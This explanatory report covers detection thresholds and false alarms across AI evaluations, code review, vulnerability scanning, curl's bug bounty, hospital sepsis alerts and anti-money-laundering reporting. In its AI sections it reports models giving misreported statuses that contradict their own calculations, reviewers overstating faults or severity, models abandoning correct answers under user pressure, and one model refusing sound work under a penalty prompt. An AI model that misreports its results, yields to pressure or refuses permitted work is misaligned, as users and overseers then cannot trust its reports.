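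Opus 5's jump from 12 to 30 probably overstates the benefit. In three earlier runs with the ordinary status, it had rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems. Compared with those runs, the field would have added between one and seven rejections. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether the model behind the service had changed or whether its results vary that much. Opus 4.8's results are better evidence, because it rejected only 7 and 9 in its two ordinary runs.

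The field may also have prompted the models to look for flaws, as well as giving them somewhere to record flaws they had already found. In most of its earlier misses, Opus 4.8 hadn't mentioned the flaw at all, yet it caught every flaw when the form had a field for defects. A box marked "no claim qualifies" could similarly prompt a fraud model to check whether any claim does, but it could also lead the model to tick the box too often.

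### Separating judgement from reporting

A model can calculate a beam's limit accurately and still accept a load above it. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, gave 12 models designs for steel beams and spinning disks, with loads and speeds set at known distances above or below the point of failure. In separate questions, they asked for the failure point, and no model's typical error exceeded 0.014%. Yet Opus 5 rejected only 1 of 20 overloaded beams, some with loads 30% above the collapse load. When it had a Python tool, Opus 5 accepted an impossible design in 28 replies, and in 22 of them its own code printed a limit below the stated load or speed.

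In their most informative comparison, Yang and Wang asked two different questions about the same designs. When they asked for a full set of answers with one overall status, Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 new impossible designs. When they asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed, it rejected all 40 and rejected none of the 40 sound designs. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which saw only the beams, also made no errors on the narrow question. These two models could evidently judge feasibility, but something about producing a full answer kept them from reporting that judgement in the status. GPT-6 Luna rejected only 14 of 20 impossible disks even on the narrow question, so it failed partly because it misjudged feasibility.

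The wording of the rule for declining also affected how often Opus 5 rejected flawed problems. Each beam problem asked for four quantities, three of which had valid answers even when the load was impossible. Under the ordinary rule, which was to answer "cannot solve" if it couldn't give a valid answer, Opus 5 rejected 3 of 20 flawed beams. It rejected 10 when it was instructed to decline if any requested quantity had no valid value, and 14 when each quantity had its own status. It rejected no sound beams under any of the rules. The rise from 3 to 10 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise from 10 to 14 could be.

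These gains did not carry over reliably to new designs, where separate statuses again added four rejections for Opus 5's beams but reduced rejections for its disks. An operator who redesigns a form would therefore have to test it on their own cases.

Opus 5 rejected 14 of 20 flawed beams when the problem asked only for the impossible quantity, and 18 of 20 when it also asked for three valid ones. This counts against the explanation that it reported "solved" to avoid throwing away three good answers along with the bad one, because it should then have rejected fewer flawed beams as the number of valid answers rose. The disagreement between the status and the text of a reply is still unexplained.

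### Rewarding a model for declining

Researchers call it abstention when a model declines to answer. Many benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Training can similarly discourage empty results, but by penalizing them rather than giving them no points.

Yang and Wang tried a prompt with different scoring, which gave one point for a correct answer, minus nine for a wrong one, and zero for "cannot solve". Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 90%. Under this prompt, Opus 4.8 went from rejecting 5 of 18 impossible disks to rejecting all 18, and Opus 5 went from 9 to 18. Neither model rejected a sound disk. But Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 16 of 20 sound beams, refusing work it could have done. The prompt also reminded models that they could decline,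 which may have mattered as much as the points.

Yang and Wang review earlier tests in which models seldom objected to a false premise unprompted but objected more often when told to check. An operator can't assume that a model will report an empty result unprompted, and the effect of inviting it to do so depends on the model.

### Code reviewers that reject correct code

In code review, the equivalent of an empty result is approving the code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked whether the code met the requirement. In one prompt they asked only for yes or no, in another they also asked for an explanation, and in the fullest they told the model to explain any "no" answer and fix the code.

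With the yes-or-no prompt, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct solutions in one set of tasks and 36% in another. With the fullest prompt, these false-alarm rates rose to 73% and 88%. GPT-4o accepted few buggy solutions even with the yes-or-no prompt, so the extra rejections caught very few more.

For two other models, asking for a fix lowered the threshold for finding fault without making them better at it. On the larger set of tasks, the fullest prompt raised the share of correct code that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected from 58.5% to 62.3%, and the share of buggy code it rejected from 93.4% to 94.6%. Its sensitivity (d') works out at 1.29 under both prompts, while its bias (c) falls from −0.86 to −0.96. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, d' goes from 1.66 to 1.69 and c from −0.44 to −0.58. A possible reason for the lower thresholds is that the models had more to write only if they answered "no".

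The form can't be the whole explanation, because the models rejected a lot of correct code even when "yes" was a complete answer. Jin and Chen sorted the reasons given in 4,190 false rejections. About 48% broadly claimed that the logic was wrong, often without a checkable example. Another 14% invented a requirement that the task didn't contain, 13% alleged a boundary error, such as counting one item too many, and 12% misread the task.

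As in the engineering problems, the models' verdicts sometimes contradicted their explanations. This happened in 61 of GPT-4o's replies, and in 93% of them it rejected code that its explanation supported. It happened in 147 of Gemini's replies, but in 88% of those it approved code while describing a fault. A reader who sees only the verdicts would get too many flags from GPT-4o and miss some of the faults that Gemini described.

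Running the code exposed many false alarms. Jin and Chen tested both the original program and the model's proposed fix, and overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix added nothing. On the larger set of tasks, the average false-alarm rate fell from 69% to 29%. The check relied partly on the benchmark's own tests, so a team without good tests would gain less. All five models are well behind current ones, so a reviewer built today may have lower false-alarm rates.

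### Searching a project and finding nothing

An agent that searches a whole project has more chances to find something that looks like a problem. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran two general coding agents on 24 live open-source projects, or parts of them, to look for specified kinds of vulnerability (flaws an attacker could exploit).

| Agent | Warnings | False warnings | Projects with no warning | Known vulnerabilities found in a separate test |
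|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 44 | 9 | 6 | 165 of 265 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 131 | 103 | 0 | 192 of 265 |

For C and C++, 9% of Codex's warnings were false, compared with 74% of Claude Code's. For Java, the figures were 32% and 82%. These are shares of each agent's warnings. Calculating false-alarm rates would require a count of all the safe code that each agent did not flag. Among specialised tools built on language models, between 81% and 100% of warnings were false.

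Claude Code reported something in every project. In the six where Codex reported nothing, all 30 of Claude Code's warnings were labelled false. A lower threshold alone wouldn't explain the difference between the two, because it should also have produced more true warnings, and Claude Code had 28 to Codex's 35. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code tended to report suspicious code before fully checking whether the problem could occur. Codex also did most of the labelling and may have been lenient with its own warnings, although people who checked 621 of the labels agreed with 94%. In the separate test on known vulnerabilities, Claude Code found more than Codex, so its readiness to report had some benefit.

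Models also tend to overstate how serious a finding is. In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) had four models, mostly small and now old, assess 384 real vulnerabilities. A fixed decision tree turned their assessments into one of four levels of urgency. All four models rated urgency too high more often than too low. Even the best, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rated it too high about 11,900 times and correctly about 22,200 times. The lowest level requires no immediate action, so the lack of a "nothing urgent" option can't explain the errors.

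Agarwal's *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) is a field study by a single researcher in which AI agents were told to refute each candidate defect. They discarded about 79% of roughly 171 candidates and lowered the severity in 8 of the 9 cases measured. The reviewing agents also made mistakes, so the 79% is not an error rate. Ten of them endorsed a weakness in the OpenSSL encryption library that a single test showed did not exist, and reviewers unanimously rejected another finding that proved real.

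### Why curl stopped paying for bug reports

The people who maintain curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, have dealt with such reports for years. From April 2019 they paid bounties to anyone who reported a genuine vulnerability. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, curl's founder Daniel Stenberg credits the programme with 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in payments. He writes that more than 15% of reports used to be confirmed vulnerabilities, but that the share fell below 5% in 2025. By the middle of that year, about a fifth of submissions were what he calls AI slop. Each report took three or four people half an hour or more, sometimes up to three hours.

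The programme ended on 31 January 2026. Stenberg blamed AI slop, worse reports from people, and reporters who seemed keener to find fault than to help. According to curl's policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, bounties gave people "too strong incentives" to invent problems. A bounty paid only for confirmed reports, but a false report had almost no downside for its sender. In the earlier toy model, a reward for good flags with no penalty for bad ones puts the cut-off at zero. The bounty can't be the full explanation, though, because other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby and Node, saw no similar surge, according to figures Stenberg obtained from HackerOne, which hosted the programme.

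The invented reports then largely disappeared, but reports kept arriving in large numbers. curl returned to HackerOne in March without a bounty, and Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports in April were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. By late October, curl had been receiving about ten a day, according to Stenberg's weekly update. The maintainers were so overloaded that they made all but the most serious reports public so that outsiders could help assess them. Models improved over the same months, so nobody can tell how much of the gain in quality came from ending the payments.

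In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg describes current reports as typically accurate but says that AI systems, like human reporters, still struggle to tell an ordinary bug from a vulnerability. A batch of reports from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that curl had asked to join, illustrates the difference. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts on 45 claimed vulnerabilities. These can be compared with earlier figures for the first 477 reports under the bounty.

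| Source of reports | Confirmed vulnerability | Ordinary bug | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty, first five and a half years | 15% | 19% | 65% |
| OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | 11% | 80% | 9% |

The scanner usually found real bugs but overstated their severity. It labeled 36 bugs as vulnerabilities, even though its report had a separate category for ordinary bugs, with 23 entries. Some of the disagreement arose because curl had recently raised its standard for a vulnerability. Stenberg still concluded that the scanner applied the label far too readily, and said that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

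### Isolating a wish to please

None of the engineering or code-review experiments varied what the user wanted, so none can show that a model supplied a finding to please someone. Yang and Wang acknowledge that they didn't design their prompts to test that explanation. A suitable experiment would change only what the user appears to want and keep the case and the reply form the same.

Two experiments described earlier come close to testing this, and their results differ. Pressure to match published results made Codex, but not Claude Code, worse at reporting that a replication task was impossible. Balani and Panda's significance-seeking prompt did not change the factual claim about a clear null result. Both experiments used explicit instructions rather than ordinary requests from which a model might infer what the operator wants.

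Without a version in which the user wants nothing in particular, a tester could easily mistake a reporting problem for sycophancy. Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 impossible designs when nobody had complained about unsolved problems. If a tester had seen the same result only after a user complained, the complaint would have looked like the cause.

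## Which way does pressure push clinical alerts and triage?

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital paused its automated alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, because nurses said there were too many. Such complaints are common in medicine, and they push the opposite way from the insurance analyst's complaint about an empty list. A hospital that gives in may raise its threshold so far that the model misses patients it should have flagged.

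Michigan had not lowered its alert threshold. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the same model's alerts in the third week before and the third week after the hospitals' first COVID-19 case, using a threshold of 6 on a scale of 0 to 100. The number of patients fell by 35% as hospitals cancelled planned operations, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The remaining patients were sicker on average, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct, but the study didn't measure accuracy.

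The nurses had a better case for changing the system than the analyst did. When staff are overstretched, each false alarm does more harm because it takes time from another sick patient, so the alert threshold should be higher. The nurses had also seen the patients behind the alerts, whereas the analyst hadn't opened the claims. But the nurses couldn't know which patients the alerts would have caught during the pause.

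### When clinicians stop weighing alerts

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention caused by receiving too many alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), a review, describes it as a shift from weighing each alert to dismissing it by habit. The usual measure is the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss. For drug-interaction warnings, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) cites override rates of 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. The 2026 review also describes a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and collected data at only one point in time, so it can't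 establish that the alerts caused these differences.

Habitual overriding reduces the number of alerts that staff act on, as a higher threshold would, but it dismisses more true alerts. Suppose that 13 of 100 alerts are true and staff dismiss 87 of the 100 at random. On average, they will act on fewer than two of the 13 true alerts. A threshold high enough to leave 13 alerts should keep more of the true ones, because it removes the lowest-scoring alerts first.

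Clinicians sometimes have reasons for overriding alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break those drugs down. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings, or 37%. The rate was 60% for patients with a previous record of such a drug and works out at about 4% for everyone else. Many clinicians may have reasoned that a patient who had already tolerated the drug could take it again. A high override rate can reflect sound judgement as well as habit, so it doesn't measure how many alerts were wrong.

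One proposal is to train software to suppress alerts based on each prescriber's past responses. Such software could learn to withhold good alerts because a tired doctor used to dismiss them. This would be the reverse of a fraud model learning to flag more cases because users complain about empty lists. It would be equally hard to notice, because nobody receives the withheld alerts.

The size of a reduction in alerts also doesn't show, by itself, whether the remaining alerts are more precise. The 2025 review describes a hospital where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later check classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant, so about four per admission mattered. The hospital withdrew the system, and a redesign cut the volume by 75%. If the remaining 12 alerts included all four that mattered, precision rose from 8% to about a third. But precision didn't change if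 the redesign removed the same proportion of significant and insignificant alerts, leaving only one that mattered.

### One model with a different threshold at each hospital

The model that Michigan paused came from Epic Systems, whose patient-record software many American hospitals use. Epic released the first version in 2018. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital decides what score triggers an alert. Michigan used a threshold of 6 on its wards, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6, according to Piatek in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

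An independent study of that version in 2021 found it much weaker than Epic had reported. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the results for nearly 40,000 hospital stays. The model sent an alert for almost one in five patients, and only 12% of them had sepsis, so staff had to check eight people to find one case. It also missed two-thirds of the cases. According to Fierce Healthcare, Epic replied that the researchers hadn't tuned the threshold appropriately.

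Tuning could not have fixed the main problem. The study measured the area under the curve, or AUROC, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the measure doesn't depend on any threshold. The model scored 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. If scores for the two groups form normal curves of equal width, then

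d' = √2 × z(AUROC)

and 0.63 corresponds to a sensitivity (d') of only about 0.5. A different threshold would have exchanged misses for false alarms without making the model better at recognising sepsis.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health organisations still used the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. These ranges correspond to a d' of roughly 1.3 to 2.0 for the second version and 0.5 to 1.4 for the first.

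To compare the four systems fairly, they found the threshold at which the new model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each.

| Health system | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Precision | Alerts per case in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 17% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 12% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 6% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 4% | 20% | 21 |

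A threshold of 14 at Michigan and one of 37 at Emory both catch 60% of sepsis cases, so an outsider can't tell from the thresholds alone which hospital has the laxer standard. That figure leaves out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because the model can't score them reliably. They made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold of 14 there would catch only about 42% of the total.

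The last two columns count the same alerts differently. Precision counts each patient once, however many times their score crosses the threshold. The final column counts every score above the threshold, judged by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. At Michigan, the model scored the typical patient 93 times, and one high score was enough to flag them. The model therefore had many chances to produce a false alarm, as did the AI agent that kept searching the insurance database.

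### What happens when the threshold falls

Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals around Boston, ran the second version for almost six months without showing clinicians the scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 198,494 visits, 5,832 of which involved sepsis. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases with a precision of 11.4%, while at a higher threshold it caught 60% with a precision of 20%.

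| | Sepsis cases caught | Visits flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 3,500 | 17,500 | 20% |
| Threshold of 9 | 4,800 | 42,100 | 11.4% |
| Added by the lower threshold | 1,300 | 24,600 | 5% |

Lowering the threshold adds about 18 false alarms for each extra case it catches, so it is worthwhile only if missing a case does more harm than 18 unnecessary checks. That may well be true of sepsis, because Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. But an alert saves time only if it arrives before the doctor suspects sepsis. Doctors order lactate tests to assess suspected sepsis, and when Dutta and colleagues excluded scores from after the first such order, the model's AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Doctors would therefore probably already have been investigating some of the 1,300 extra cases.

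Hospitals have also accepted missed cases to spare their staff false alarms. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) describes an emergency department where an earlier screening process had produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged. For its next model, the team chose a threshold intended to avoid alert fatigue. The model caught 76% of cases, just short of the 80% target, and produced fewer false alarms than the team had planned for. Because the team had set both targets in advance, anyone could see how far detection fell short with the higher threshold.

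More often, only the benefit of reducing alerts is visible. *Implementation and evaluation of a Sepsis Best Practice Advisory alert* (Reilly, Peleg and colleagues, 2025) reports that limiting alerts to scores above 5 on an Epic sepsis model cut their number by 54%. Staff notice such a reduction immediately, but someone would have to follow the patients who no longer triggered an alert to find out how many of them had sepsis.

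### Fewer alerts at the same threshold

A hospital can also remove alerts it knows are useless. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* (2024) examined a children's intensive care unit where alerts fired more than twice as often as staff wanted, and found that routine breathing treatments prompted about 15% of them. Ochsner Health's *Revolutionizing Sepsis Management* (2024) describes a hospital group in the southern United States that excludes hospice patients, intensive-care patients and those already on antibiotics from its alerts. If few of the excluded patients would have benefited from an alert, staff get fewer false alarms and miss little. A higher threshold would have cut alerts for all patients, including those with sepsis that staff had not yet noticed.

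It is riskier to mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first, as many hospitals do. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, simulated this with 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. They used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, and did not retrain the model locally. There were six false alerts for every true one when they counted each patient once, and 24 when they counted every prediction. When they muted alerts for eight hours after each trigger, the AUROC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suggest that early false alarms, common in patients who later develop sepsis, silenced the alerts that would have come closer to its onset.

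Wong, Currey and colleagues still recommend muting because it greatly reduces the number of alerts, though the remaining ones are no more accurate. The two positions are easier to reconcile if somebody examines the patient after the first alert and keeps watching, which a simulation on old records can't capture. If staff dismiss the first alert by habit, muting removes the second chance to catch the case.

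A third approach is to label alerts by strength, so that clinicians can give weaker alerts less weight. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) describes a model, tested on patients at an English hospital, that has a red level at a score of 80, chosen to limit unnecessary alerts, and an amber level at 50. Ochsner also has several alert levels.

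### Pressure on hospitals to find more cases

Hospitals also have reasons to want more sepsis alerts. According to Ochsner Health, since 2024 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, has partly based its payments on how fully hospitals deliver a set of sepsis treatments. When Ochsner's system rates a patient as very high risk, it prompts the clinician to order a lactate test and preselects the order. A clinician who declines must click a button labelled "Cancelling order, disregard protocol." A low override rate could therefore mean that the alerts are good or that declining them is unpleasant.

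Ochsner chose its thresholds by comparing hit rates and false-alarm rates, and nothing in its account suggests that payments changed them. It reports that deaths among patients admitted with sepsis fell from 842 in 2022 to 730 in 2023, and that its risk-adjusted mortality fell by nearly 20%. But Ochsner changed its training, staffing and treatment procedures as well as its alerts, so the improvement can't be credited to the model alone.

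Comparing death rates before and after an alert is introduced can also make a low threshold look more effective than it is. Suppose a hospital diagnoses sepsis in 100 patients and 15 die. If more sensitive alerts then lead it to diagnose another 50 patients with milder illness, all of whom would have recovered without the alert, the death rate falls from 15% to 10% although no lives have been saved. Dutta and colleagues raise this problem about an earlier study that credited Epic's first version with a large fall in sepsis deaths. Risk adjustment, which Ochsner used, reduces the distortion if it fully accounts for how ill each patient was.

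### Why hospitals accept over-triage and what it costs

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Over-triage (a false alarm) means treating a patient as more urgent than the illness warrants, and under-triage (a miss) means treating a patient as less urgent. Hospitals accept some over-triage because a needless blood test usually does much less harm than an untreated infection.

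The small harms of false alerts add up. Among patients admitted through Mass General Brigham's emergency departments, the best-balanced threshold was 18. It caught 69% of sepsis cases but would have flagged 15,419 of 43,247 admissions, more than a third. About 12,400 of those patients didn't have sepsis. At Ochsner, clinicians can put a worrying patient on a watch, with vital signs checked hourly for four hours. If Mass General Brigham did this for everyone flagged, the patients without sepsis would get about 50,000 extra checks in under six months. Some patients might also receive antibiotics they didn't need.

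Beds and staff limit how much over-triage a hospital can handle. If the last intensive-care bed goes to a patient who could have stayed on a ward, the next patient who needs it has to wait. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (2026) therefore recommends setting thresholds according to available beds and staff as well as the model's accuracy. On that view, a threshold that was right in June may be too low during a winter outbreak, when fewer beds are free.

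*From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) proposes that clinicians agree on a limit for alerts before developers train a model. Its example is a 20-bed intensive care unit where a model scores each patient six times a day, or 120 scores in total. If 5% of them trigger an alert and precision is 20%, staff get six alerts a day, of which about five need no action. If staff will tolerate only two a day and want at least one in three (33% precision) to be useful, the model can alert on no more than 1.7% of scores. This alert budget makes the staff's demand explicit, but it has to remain a maximum. If managers start to expect two alerts a day, the budget becomes a quota, and on quiet days the model can meet it only by alerting on weak cases.

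### Medical language models under pressure

Epic's sepsis model calculates its score from data such as vital signs and laboratory results, so a nurse's complaint can't directly change it. But a language model can read the complaint along with the patient's notes. Several experiments have tested whether language models change their medical answers when a user objects, mostly with models that have since been replaced.

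Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, put 500 medical and 500 mathematical questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now superseded. Like Basta and colleagues, they then challenged both right and wrong answers, with rebuttals ranging from plain disagreement to an invented citation with an abstract. On the mathematical questions, 4,853 replies changed towards the right answer and 531 towards a wrong one. On the medical questions, the split was almost even, with 1,826 changing towards the right answer and 1,719 towards a wrong one.

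The contrast fits Yang and colleagues' finding that models resist pressure better when they can check an answer, since a model can redo algebra but often can't verify medical advice. But these counts depend on how many answers were right at first, so they don't give the hit and false-alarm rates needed to calculate d'. Rebuttals with citations produced the most changes towards wrong answers and the fewest towards right ones. Another model graded the replies, and Fanous and colleagues checked only 20 of its medical verdicts against a doctor's.

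Pressure from users can also change a model's answers about a medical image, even though the image stays the same. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models*, gave 16 image-reading models about 5,000 medical image questions. They added seven kinds of pressure, including corrections from supposed experts, claims that others agreed, and emotional appeals. On average, the models changed 55.2% of their correct answers. Models specialised for medicine did so most often, at 70.5%, compared with 43.6% for commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, both now superseded.

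Those rates are far higher than ordinary use would produce, because Xu and colleagues kept only questions on which pressure had already made some model change a correct answer. That selection could also distort the comparison between specialist and general models, depending on which models they used to select the questions. Medical training didn't make the specialist models immune to pressure, but how much worse they did than the general models is uncertain.

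In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models 400 yes-or-no questions about real scans, such as whether both kidneys were visible. When a model answered correctly, a simulated user pushed for the opposite answer up to ten times. In half of the conversations, the user also attached a forged prescription stating the opposite answer. In the main version, where the models weren't told that any document was fake, they abandoned 80.1% of their correct answers. The rate ranged from 54.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B to 99.6% for MedGemma-4B, a model trained for medicine.

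The forgery had opposite effects on two of the models. When the user simply insisted, Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned 89.6% of its correct answers with the forgery and 45.9% without it. When the user cited specialists, Qwen3-VL-8B abandoned 50.9% with the forgery and 77.7% without it. The forgery made no significant difference in most of the other comparisons.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the prescription made Qwen3-VL-8B re-examine the image. Their evidence is that, when the model first answered wrongly and the user endorsed the mistake, it switched to the right answer 47% of the time without the prescription and 70% with it. But the user was wrong in both sets of questions, so a model that rejected the answer of any user who produced a suspicious document would do well on both without re-examining the image. To rule that out, the researchers would need conversations in which the user brings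 a document and is right.

### Does pressure change the urgency or only the explanation?

All three experiments measured whether a model changed an answer, and none had it assign a level of urgency. Their overall rates also combine new false alarms with new misses, so the rates don't show whether pressure lowered the threshold for reporting disease.

The forged prescriptions show that a model can change its verdict while much of its explanation stays sound. In 116 of the 715 conversations where Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned its correct answer after seeing the forgery, it rejected the document as evidence and adopted the document's answer in the same reply. More often, it rejected the document first and switched later. Of the 385 conversations in which it rejected the prescription while still holding the correct answer, 77% ended with the wrong one, compared with 11% of 513 for Qwen3-VL-8B. If a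 triage model did the same, a nurse who read the whole reply might notice the contradiction, but software that sorted patients by the final verdict would use the wrong answer.

In the earlier studies of emergency triage, models' implied thresholds shifted with the amount of reasoning, and clinically irrelevant changes in wording altered their advice. A patient who demands a scan or an ambulance could therefore plausibly receive a higher urgency level, but the studies don't show how often that happens or whether the model would also catch more real emergencies.

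A patient's insistence is harder to judge than the analyst's complaint because it can itself be evidence. If people with a dangerous illness insist on urgent care twice as often as people without one, insistence raises a 5% risk to about 9.5%, and a model that ignored it would make a mistake. Patients can also press for less care, for example by playing down chest pain because they want to go home. A model that went along with them would under-triage them, and an experiment in which every patient demanded more care would miss this error.

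## Do fraud systems flag more when institutions reward volume?

A bank can face a large fine for failing to report a money launderer, but reporting an innocent customer usually costs it only the paperwork. This difference rewards volume even if no manager asks for it. Banks also have reasons to flag less, because every alert takes staff time and may cause trouble with a profitable customer.

### From a transaction to a report

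Monitoring software checks transactions against rules, such as one for repeated cash deposits just below a legal limit, and raises an alert when an account crosses a threshold. The bank chooses the rules and the thresholds. A first-level analyst then either clears the alert under the bank's written policy or passes it to an investigator. If the investigator still finds the activity suspicious, the bank files a suspicious-activity report. In the United States, the report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Police and tax investigators can search FinCEN's database, and they make the final selection by deciding which reports to pursue.

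The law deliberately leaves "suspicious" vague so that launderers can't learn a simple rule and evade it. But banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not they suspect the customer.

AI agents can now do much of the analyst's work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) gives an example profile for an alert-triage agent that is allowed to read the case, draft the narrative and recommend an outcome. An analyst must approve the outcome, and the agent cannot close a case or file a report. Even so, its recommendations could shift the threshold the analyst applies in practice.

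### The crying-wolf model

If a bank loses much more from a missed case than from a useless report, it protects itself by reporting on weak suspicion, which is called defensive reporting. Takáts (2006) worked out in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* when this practice becomes harmful.

In the model, a bank handles one transaction, which has a small probability of being money laundering. The bank can pay to examine it and gets a high or low signal, which is right more often than not. It then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The government sees only whether a report arrived, and uses that to decide how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank didn't report, but never for a useless report.

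Let p be the probability of laundering given the signal, I the chance that the government uncovers unreported laundering, F the fine and c the cost of a report. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × I × F, so the bank reports when

p > c / (I × F)

The harm to an innocent customer and the investigator's wasted time don't appear in this cut-off, because the bank doesn't pay for them.

Suppose 1% of transactions are laundering, the bank's signal is right 90% of the time, a report costs $100 and the government uncovers one in ten unreported cases. The probability of laundering is then 8.3% after a high signal and 0.11% after a low one. If the fine is $500,000, the bank reports transactions whose probability of laundering is above 0.2%. Only those with high signals qualify, or 108 of every 1,000. If the fine is $1 million, the cut-off falls to 0.1% and the bank reports all 1,000. The share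 of reported transactions that are laundering falls from 8.3% to 1%, the same rate investigators would have assumed without any reports.

A very small fine also fails, because the bank saves money by not examining transactions. If each examination costs $10, the fine in this example must be at least about $23,000 for the bank to examine them. Takáts therefore predicts that prosecutions first rise as fines increase and then fall back to their original level. He proposes lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report. With a $100 fee, the fine in the example could reach about $1.8 million before the bank reported everything. The model also implies that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate more and each dollar of fine will already have a greater effect on the bank.

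The result depends heavily on the assumption that a report carries one bit of information. Real reports include a narrative, and investigators can search them by name. A useless report wastes little time if no investigator looks up the person it names. Dilution should be worse where investigators read reports one by one to find new suspects.

### What the official counts can and can't show

Takáts found American data that fitted the model. Fines and reports both rose steeply from the mid-1990s. Filings by banks and other depository institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained that institutions were filing reports regardless of how suspicious the conduct was. But prosecutors' priorities also changed after the attacks of September 2001,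 which could explain some of the fall in prosecutions.

Suspicious-activity reports have kept increasing, from 4.3 million in 2022 to 4.8 million in 2025, a rise of about 12%, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). These totals alone don't show whether the rise comes from defensive reporting, more crime or better detection. Distinguishing these would require knowing what share of reports proved useful and how that share had changed.

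That share is unknown. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) that law enforcement agencies largely don't collect data on their use of the reports. Most existing figures are based on investigations rather than reports. Among investigations that the tax service's criminal division opened in 2025, 88.6% had at least one bank filing of some kind linked to the main subject, but only 11.7% began with a filing. The first figure isn't necessarily strong evidence that reports are useful. If investigators routinely search a database of millions of reports, they may find one on most of their subjects while never opening most of the reports.

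Counting from the reports gives a much smaller number. FinCEN lists about 20,000 suspicious-activity reports from 2025 that named subjects in five FBI programmes, roughly 0.4% of that year's total. This is a minimum estimate of how many reports are useful, because it leaves out other agencies and reports that will matter later.

The GAO has better data on cash reports. In *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), it found that agencies searching the reports in 2023 opened fewer than 3% of those filed over the previous decade. These reports don't test the crying-wolf model, because banks have no discretion over whether to file them, but they do show how inflation can lower a threshold in real terms. The $10,000 threshold dates from 1972 and would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had kept up with inflation. At that level, banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports.

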